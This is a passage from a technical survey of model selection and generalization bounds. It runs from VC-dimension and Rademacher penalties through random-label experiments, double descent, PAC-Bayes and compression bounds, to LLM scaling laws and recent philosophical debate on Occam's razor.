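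The training error in the parity problem falls well before n/2, because some of the many parities fit the sample by chance. The published proof describes the error as flat until n/2, but the argument still holds because it only needs the training error to be lower than in the noise problem. The proof's condition on the noise rate is a more serious mistake, because it leaves fewer than n/2 ordinary examples, too few to identify the parity. The numbers above avoid this problem.

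Held-out selection solves both problems if it holds out a tenth of the data, because 0.54n ordinary examples remain for training. If it holds out a fifth, only 0.48n remain and it fails on the parity problem. The risk drops suddenly between these two training sizes, a possibility that the guarantee for held-out selection allows for.

The theorem assumes that the rule uses only the training error and d/n, so it doesn't cover penalties computed from the data, but these can fail too. In the parity problem, the random-sign penalty of Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi is about 0.57 for the class that contains the target, which already exceeds the penalized sum of about 0.30 for a constant. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems have to be tuned to the sample size, and that parity functions may be atypical because their risk drops so suddenly. The result is also consistent with the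 oracle inequality, which gives only a weak guarantee for a class whose dimension is half the sample size.

### Rademacher penalties on the same task

Kearns and colleagues had asked whether any penalty could approach the correct complexity faster than GRM without then overfitting. Koltchinskii's version of the random-sign penalty did so in Lozano's *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, which tested it on the interval task with 20% noise and 50 to 2,000 examples. Its error was lower than GRM's up to about 1,300 examples and almost the same after that. Compared with held-out selection, its error was similar below 900 examples and lower above.

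With 1,000 examples, the Rademacher rule selected about 100 label changes, while GRM selected fewer. The Rademacher penalty also followed the actual gap between risk and training error more closely over most of the range of complexities. GRM was closer only for classes with fewer than about 200 changes.

However, Lozano's successful rule adds the random-sign average only once, which is half the penalty that the theory supports, since the inequality that bounds the expected gap includes it twice. The experiment also covered only one target and one noise rate, and relied on the algorithm that finds the exact minimum for the flipped labels.

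### Vapnik's bound with practical constants

For regression, Vapnik's bound multiplies the training error by a factor instead of adding a penalty. Some constants in it depend on the unknown distribution. In 1999, Cherkassky, Shao, Mulier and Vapnik replaced them with practical values. Their rule selects the class with the smallest value of

$$\hat R\,\Big/\,\Big(1-\sqrt{p-p\ln p+\frac{\ln n}{2n}}\Big),\qquad p=\frac{h}{n},$$

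where h is the VC-dimension, and the value counts as infinite if the denominator is not positive. With these constants it is a practical rule and no longer a proven bound.

One can compare it with AIC and with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces the 2 in AIC's penalty 2σ²D/n with ln n. If we estimate the noise variance from the residuals, these also multiply the training error by a factor. With 100 examples the factors are:

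| Coefficients | AIC | BIC | Vapnik's bound, practical constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 2.47 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 2.15 | 3.82 |

To justify going from 10 coefficients to 20, the training error has to fall by 19% under AIC, 30% under BIC and 35% under Vapnik's rule. Vapnik's rule should therefore behave more like BIC than AIC.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman compared AIC, BIC and structural risk minimization in their 2001 textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, and concluded that structural risk minimization "performs poorly overall". Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, used the same data and found that structural risk minimization beat AIC on every data set and did about as well as BIC. They attributed the difference to a loose application of the method, and stressed that the comparison depends on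 a good estimate of the VC-dimension. They proposed a new estimate for nearest-neighbor regression, which has no obvious number of parameters.

In *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"* (2003), Hastie and colleagues replied that they had apparently not applied the method in the best way, and that their original simulation contained careless errors. They had corrected the errors in later printings and changed their verdict to "mixed". The exchange leaves little support for the original verdict, but it does not show that the method is better than BIC. In *Model complexity control and statistical learning theory* (2002), Cherkassky limits his own claim to settings where the bounds apply rigorously.

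The practical constants matter a great deal for networks. If we use the dimension bounds from the worked selection as h and treat its invented training errors as squared errors, the penalty factors are 1.21, 1.44 and 1.71. Multiplying the training errors by these factors gives 0.243, 0.173 and 0.171, so the rule narrowly selects three hidden layers, whereas the additive penalty from the same dimension bounds selected one hidden layer.

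### Measuring the dimension

Guyon and colleagues tried penalties based on an effective dimension instead of the number of weights. They trained linear classifiers on 600 small images of handwritten digits and tested them on another 600. With weight decay, they counted each direction in weight space as λ/(λ + c), where λ measures the curvature of the training loss in that direction and c is the strength of the decay.

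The decay strength that minimized Vapnik's bound also minimized the test error. At that strength, the effective dimension was a third of the number of weights, and the test error was 6.3%, compared with 12.7% with almost no decay. Classifiers that also used products of pairs of pixels had about 66,000 weights but an effective dimension of only 196. A penalty based on the number of weights would have excluded these classifiers, even though they had the lowest test errors, down to 0.8%.

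Vapnik, Levin and LeCun proposed a way to measure the dimension from data when there is no formula for it. *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) describes the procedure. One computes the maximal discrepancy on generated samples of several sizes, which falls as the samples grow, and then finds the dimension h whose theoretical curve fits these values best.

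McDonald and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true dimension with high probability, so it can be used in a risk bound with a margin for error. The constants in their inequality are too large for this to be practical. Near a dimension of 10 and a sample size of 100, increasing the dimension h by one raises the theoretical curve by only 0.011. At that slope, the inequality requires about 1.7 billion training runs to place the estimate within 1 of the true value with 95% confidence. They also assume that the theoretical curve describes the expected discrepancy exactly. In general, the discrepancy depends on the distribution and on how well the training works, so Guyon and colleagues call the estimated value an effective dimension.

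Mpoudeu and Clarke (2019), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, adapt the method to regression. They fit one model to each half of a resampled data set, compare the errors each model makes on the other half, and fit a theoretical curve multiplied by a free constant. They then select the model whose number of coefficients is closest to its estimated dimension.

In a simulation with 70 true coefficients and 700 observations, the estimate at the correct size was about 61, though this was still lower than the estimate at any other size. With 2,000 observations and better-chosen sample sizes for the curve, the estimate at the correct size was about 70.

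Mpoudeu and Clarke also tried two real data sets. For the winner's average speed in 103 editions of the Tour de France, the method selected four terms built from the year and the distance. AIC and cross-validation selected the same model, and BIC selected three terms. For 2,912 observations of wheat yield, the method selected 14 terms, while AIC, BIC and cross-validation all selected one. They consider the larger model the only reasonable one because yield must depend on more than one term. However, the 14-term model's cross-validation error was 0.6% higher than the one-term model's, so the held-out data do not support this choice.

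The estimates also hardly depended on the model. They were 4 for all five Tour de France models and 13 or 14 for every wheat model, although the dimension of a linear model is known and grows with each added term. The method therefore seems to measure some property of the data more than the richness of each model class.

### From these tests to neural networks

None of these experiments trained a network with a hidden layer by gradient descent. The interval functions correspond to networks with one input and one hidden layer of threshold units, but they were fitted by exact minimization. Guyon and colleagues used linear and quadratic classifiers, Mpoudeu and Clarke used linear regression, and the dispute over Vapnik's bound concerned simple regression methods.

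The comparison on the interval task probably makes GRM look better than it should, because the dimension there is known almost exactly. For the smallest ReLU network in the worked selection, the dimension bound is about 20 times the number of weights. If GRM had used a dimension 20 times too large on the interval task, it would have selected a constant over the correct 100 changes until there were about 17,800 examples instead of 890. The Rademacher penalty's success carries over to networks only if training comes close to the lowest error on random labels, which is hard to check.

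The held-out guarantee requires neither a dimension nor an exact minimum, so it applies to networks of any depth, including those large enough to fit every training label. How much the error increases from having fewer training examples does depend on the network. One can estimate this increase by training the same architecture on, say, 80% and 90% of the data and comparing the held-out errors.

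## Selecting among networks with more weights than examples

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained fully connected ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, which has n = 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each cropped image has 28 × 28 pixels in three colors, which gives 2,352 inputs. Their network with three hidden layers of 512 units has L = 4 and W = 1,735,178, about 35 weights per image, so no rule based on the dimension bounds would select it.

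### Penalties above 1

The bounds apply to yes/no classifiers, so suppose the task is to distinguish the six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 from the four kinds of vehicle. The network then needs one output unit instead of ten, which reduces W slightly to 1,730,561. The table uses the layer-by-layer bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the penalty √((V ln(2n) + ln 4)/n).

| Hidden layers | W | Bound on V | V/n | Penalty |
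|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear classifier) | 2,353 | 2,353 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 1 unit | 2,355 | 33,135 | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| 512 units | 1,205,249 | 38.5 million | 770 | 94 |
| 512, 512, 512 | 1,730,561 | 115.5 million | 2,311 | 163 |

Every network with a hidden layer has a penalty above 1, and the penalties differ from each other by more than 1, so the rule picks the smallest network on the list whatever the training errors are. If the list includes a classifier that always answers "animal", which has a training error of 0.40 and almost no penalty, the rule picks that, since even a linear classifier with a perfect fit would have a larger sum of training error and penalty.

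Sharper formulas lower the penalties to 0.47 for the linear classifier, 0.74 for the single hidden unit and 1.18 for the two large networks, but all are still above 0.40. A better theorem could not lower the penalty for the large networks much. Anthony and Bartlett's construction for one hidden layer shatters 2,352 × 256 + 1 = 602,113 points with 256 threshold units, and 512 ReLUs can reproduce those units. For some distribution, the gap between risk and training error is therefore at least 1 − 50,000/602,113, or 0.92.

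### Networks that fit random labels

On the real ten-class task, the large networks do far better than a constant prediction, which would be right 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also trained each architecture on a copy of the data with random labels. The table shows the percent accuracy of networks trained without weight decay or random cropping. Inception and AlexNet are small versions of those convolutional networks.

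| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 |

All four networks fit the true labels perfectly, but the gap between their training and test accuracy ranges from 14 to 49 points. The number of weights explains little of this variation. Inception has slightly fewer weights than the network with three hidden layers, but its gap is less than a third as large.

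The random labels also rule out defending the theory by supposing that gradient descent can reach only a small, simple part of the class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give the reason in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If the reachable part were simple, training error would be close to risk for any labels. With random labels the risk is necessarily high, so the training error would also be high, but it is almost zero.

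Estimating the penalty from the data does not help here, because with two classes, a network that can fit any labels has a random-sign penalty of 1, the largest possible value. Zhang and colleagues tested networks on ten classes, but they expect the same result with two.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points with d inputs. For the 50,000 images this is 102,352 weights, a seventeenth of the largest network in the table. Every hidden unit projects the input onto the same direction, chosen so that no two points coincide. The points are then ordered along this direction, and each unit switches on just before a different one. The first unit's output weight fits the first point, the second unit's fits the second point without changing the output at the first, and so on.

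The experiment gave similar results on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, and 91.2% with dropout and weight decay. Trained on the true labels, it classified 59.8% of the test images correctly without regularization and 77.8% with all the usual regularizers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test error.

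*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on images with random labels, then on fresh examples. The first stage sometimes made the second easier, and sometimes hurt it because the later layers had specialized. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the random-label results to mean that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, and that a useful bound must also take into account margins, norms, compression, priors or properties of the data.

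### Test error past the point of perfect fit

In the classical picture, test error first falls and then rises as the network grows. Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that it often falls again once the network is larger than needed to fit every training example, sometimes below its first minimum. They found this "double descent" in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that others had observed similar curves decades earlier.

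Least squares shows how a second descent can arise. With 100 examples, D independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1, the noise adds D/(99 − D) to the expected test error if D is below 99. If D is above 101, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the noise adds 100/(D − 101) when we choose the one with the smallest norm.

| Inputs D | 20 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
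| Error from noise | 0.25 | 1.02 | 10 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

Near D = 100, barely one solution exists, and it needs huge weights to fit the noise. With 1,000 inputs there are many solutions, and the smallest spreads the noise thinly over all its weights. But if the true weights are spread evenly over the 1,000 inputs, this solution also misses 90% of the signal's variance. The second descent therefore goes below the first minimum only if the larger model is also well suited to the target.

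If a penalty grows with the size of the network, the sum of training error and penalty can only rise with size once the training error reaches zero. A rule that minimizes this sum therefore never selects a network from the second descent, however small a constant we multiply the penalty by. For example, both fully connected networks in the table above have zero training error, so the rule selects the one with a single hidden layer over the other.

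The shape of some of these curves may depend on how one counts parameters. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that, for several of Belkin's methods, the curve has the classical U-shape when plotted against the effective number of parameters. Their analysis does not cover deep networks.

### Testing complexity measures on 10,000 networks

Norms, margins and other measures might still rank networks correctly where the number of weights fails. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They systematically varied settings such as width, depth, learning rate and weight decay so they could compare networks that differ in only one setting. Without this control, a measure can look good by accident. If a higher learning rate both shrinks a norm and narrows the gap between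 training and test error, the norm will track the gap even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

The counting measures ranked the networks in the wrong direction overall, because larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. Many norm measures also did badly, and the product of the layers' spectral norms correlated strongly and negatively with the gap. The most promising measures were based on how much the loss rises when the trained weights are perturbed, a quantity that also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a follow-up in which participants submitted their own measures without having to train thousands of networks themselves.

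A norm penalty can favor the model with the higher test error, as it would have in a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They fitted handwritten digits perfectly with a kernel method, which chooses the solution of smallest norm. Preprocessing the images raised this norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### An argument against uniform bounds

The penalties from earlier sections that bound the gap bound it for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this approach can fail even for the smallest reasonable class, the set of classifiers that gradient descent produces. In their examples, every classifier in this set has risk below a small ε, yet a two-sided uniform bound on the gap is at least 1 − ε.

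A simplified numerical case illustrates the argument. Let each label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.1y, and 10,000 noise coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance 0.0002. One gradient step from zero on 100 examples gives a linear classifier with weights proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ.

On a new example, the signal adds 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the score for the correct label, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 0.2. The noise causes a mistake only if it lowers the score by more than five standard deviations, so the risk is about 3 in 10 million.

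Suppose we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training sample and leave the signals and labels alone. The weights contain a copy of each training example's noise, which originally added about 2 to that example's score. After the reversal it subtracts about 2, so the score is about −1 and the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample was exactly as likely as the original. So for almost every sample, a two-sided bound must also cover a classifier that gradient descent could have produced from the reversed sample. That classifier has almost no risk but an error of 100% on the original sample.

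One of several replies is that the failure is harmless, because a penalty only has to cover cases where the risk exceeds the training error, and in the example the risk is never more than 3 in 10 million. However, proving the one-sided bound this way requires already knowing that every classifier in the set has low risk, which weakens the reply.

Another reply is to bound the error of a simpler substitute classifier. In the example, the classifier that keeps only the signal weight makes nearly the same predictions on new data, and it belongs to a tiny class for which uniform bounds work well. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy developed this approach in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020). Nagarajan's own thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that uniform bounds may still work when gradient descent runs with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

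### Charging for the description of the trained network

Compression bounds charge each network for the length of its own description. We fix a code before seeing the data, in which no network's bit string is the beginning of another's. If L(f) is the length of the string for f in bits, the values 2^(−L(f)) sum to at most 1, so they can serve as shares of the failure probability, just as the shares pₖ did for classes. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network f satisfies

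$$R(f)\le \hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{L(f)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 32 bits per weight, this is the bit-counting penalty from the worked selection. It is about 20 for the image classifier with 1.7 million weights. Reducing it to 0.1 with 50,000 images would require describing the trained network in about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this. They apply to a network whose weights we draw at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. They replace L(f) ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from a distribution P fixed in advance, which measures how far training has moved the weights from those likely under P. If many nearby weights work equally well, Q can be broad, which keeps the divergence small.

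In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first useful PAC-Bayes bounds for trained networks. For their digit classifiers with one, two and three hidden layers, the bounds on the error were 16.1%, 18.6% and 20.1%, while the dimension bounds were useless. The PAC-Bayes bound also distinguished real labels from random ones, for which it was above 100%. But it grew with depth while the test error fell, so minimizing the bound would have selected the network with one hidden layer, which had the highest test error.

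*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work on larger data sets, including a bound of 40.9% on the ImageNet error of MobileViT, a compact image classifier. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give an error of 99.9%. The review also notes the main drawback, that most of these bounds hold for a compressed or randomized version of the network and not for the network one would use.

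The code also need not describe anything fixed before the data arrived. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this for language models trained further on tasks with checkable answers. The complexity penalty in its bound covers only the change from the pre-trained weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and applies the penalty to the prompt.

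### Bounds for large language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word fragment or character, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Let C be the length of the model's description in nats (bits times ln 2) divided by the number of training tokens. With a vocabulary of size v, the bound of Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, allows a gap of about

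$$C\ln v+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,$$

where Σ reflects how much the loss varies. They described each model by rounding its weights to a few bits. The number of weights per token stays the same as these models grow, but larger models lose less from rounding and their losses vary less, so the bound improves with size.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter description. They train two copies of a model, a teacher that learns from real text and a student that learns only from text it generates itself. At each step the student generates a numbered list of random candidate batches. The encoder picks one so that, overall, the chosen batches have the teacher's distribution, and records only that batch's number. Anyone with the starting weights, the random seed and these numbers can repeat the student's training exactly.

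This takes few bits because a step needs bits only where teacher and student disagree. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 50% and the teacher 60%. Recording a particular toss takes 1 bit with the student's probabilities. If any toss drawn from the teacher's distribution will do, sending one takes only about 0.03 bits on average when many tosses are sent together.

The resulting bounds rank models correctly. On two billion characters of web text, the bound falls from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grows from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, so minimizing it selects the largest model, which also has the lowest test loss. With 20 characters of training text per weight, the guaranteed gap for the largest model is 0.26 nats. By the formula above, a gap this small requires a description of at most about half a bit per weight. At 4 bits per weight the gap would be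 at least 1.16 nats, and at 32 bits it would exceed 6.5 nats, more than the 4.56-nat loss from guessing uniformly among the 96 characters. The bound also detects overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens many times, the bound was lowest after about one pass.

These guarantees have limits. They hold for the student, which is a slightly worse copy of the teacher. They concern a fresh next token after each passage in the training text, which is not quite the same as performance on new documents. And computing the length of the description takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, so it is an expensive way to choose a model that a held-out set could choose directly. (Producing the description itself would take far longer, but the bound only requires that it exists.)

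### How practitioners choose network size in 2026

For image classifiers and other models of moderate size, people still usually train several candidates and compare their errors on held-out data. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 held-out images, so with four candidates, all the measured accuracies are within 1.6 points of the true ones with probability 95%. This is enough to rank Inception above AlexNet and both above the fully connected networks, but not to order the two fully connected networks, whose measured accuracies differ by only 1.9 points.

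The largest language models are too expensive to train in several sizes. Developers start from a compute budget, which is roughly proportional to the number of weights W times the number of training tokens D, and ask how to divide it. They train many small models, fit a curve to their held-out losses and extrapolate. A common form is

$$\text{loss}\approx E+\frac{a}{W^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}.$$

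The second term resembles approximation error and the third resembles estimation error, but the constants come from measurements instead of worst-case theorems. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of D to W is the same for every budget. With a budget 100 times larger, it is then best to use ten times as many weights and tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached this conclusion in 2022, as the survey *EfficientLLM* (2025) recounts. To test it, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than the earlier Gopher, which took about as much computation to train but had 280 billion weights and only about 300 billion tokens. Their ratio of about 20 tokens per weight is still a standard reference point. Qiu and colleagues use it in their 2026 experiments, where they also tune the learning rate on a small model and transfer it to the larger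 ones.

At that ratio there are more tokens than weights, but the dimension bounds are no more useful. Twenty examples per weight is far too few to make the penalty small, and the ReLU bounds don't apply to these models anyway because their attention layers compute exponentials. Overfitting is a minor concern when training uses each token only once. The loss on each new batch, measured before the model trains on it, is then a held-out loss.

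A fitted curve is not guaranteed to hold beyond the network sizes used to fit it. It also depends on the training recipe, so changing the data or the optimizer can change the best size. It still gives the developer a forecast to check as training proceeds.

### What a preference for simple classes can still justify

Two philosophical papers from June and August 2026 reconsider Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simplicity, in light of these results. In the June paper, Sterkenburg defends the classical rule as a means to an end. He argues that anyone who wants a guarantee that training error will be close to risk, whatever the distribution, has to trade fit for simplicity when the full class is too rich. This argument does not assume that the truth is simple.

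Penalized selection works because it can greatly reduce the error bound and at worst increases it slightly, compared with minimizing the training error over the largest class. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC-dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best function is in class 25, the bound for penalized selection is a little over half as large. If the best function is only in class 100, the bound is about 2% larger. A low training error in an early class is a good sign, while a high training error or the selection of a much later class suggests starting again with different classes.

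This argument has little force for the image classifiers. Every class large enough to be interesting has a penalty above 1, so there is no early class to get lucky with. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the success of very rich classes without regularization raises the question of whether the norm is still relevant. He also mentions that validation may be preferable when data are plentiful. Held-out data provide the same kind of assurance about the selected network without requiring a simple class, which weakens the case for accepting the limits of a simple class to get that assurance.

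By the theorems, no generalization guarantee holds for all distributions unless the class is simple. This does not imply that a rich class will generalize badly, a distinction Sterkenburg and colleagues stress in the August paper. The success of large networks is therefore consistent with the classical theory, but it shows that the theory's explanation of generalization, a simple class or a trade-off of fit for simplicity, does not apply to them.

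Many researchers now say that large networks generalize because, among all the functions that fit the data, training favors a simple one, with a small norm, a smooth graph or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues direct their main criticism at this explanation. They argue that it uses "simple" in a different sense from the classical theorems, which concern the richness of a class of functions. Whether a single function is simple depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no comparable theorem that links this kind of simplicity to a small generalization gap.

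Compression bounds seem to be a counterexample, since they give a guarantee for an individual network. The paper replies that these bounds are tight only if networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. This is a sound objection to using the bounds as an explanation, because they do not explain why real images or text should allow short descriptions. The objection matters less for selection. If the assumption is false, the descriptions are long and the bound is large but still valid, so the user can tell from the bound that the assumption failed.

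Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who argue that the bias of ReLU networks toward simple functions is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.
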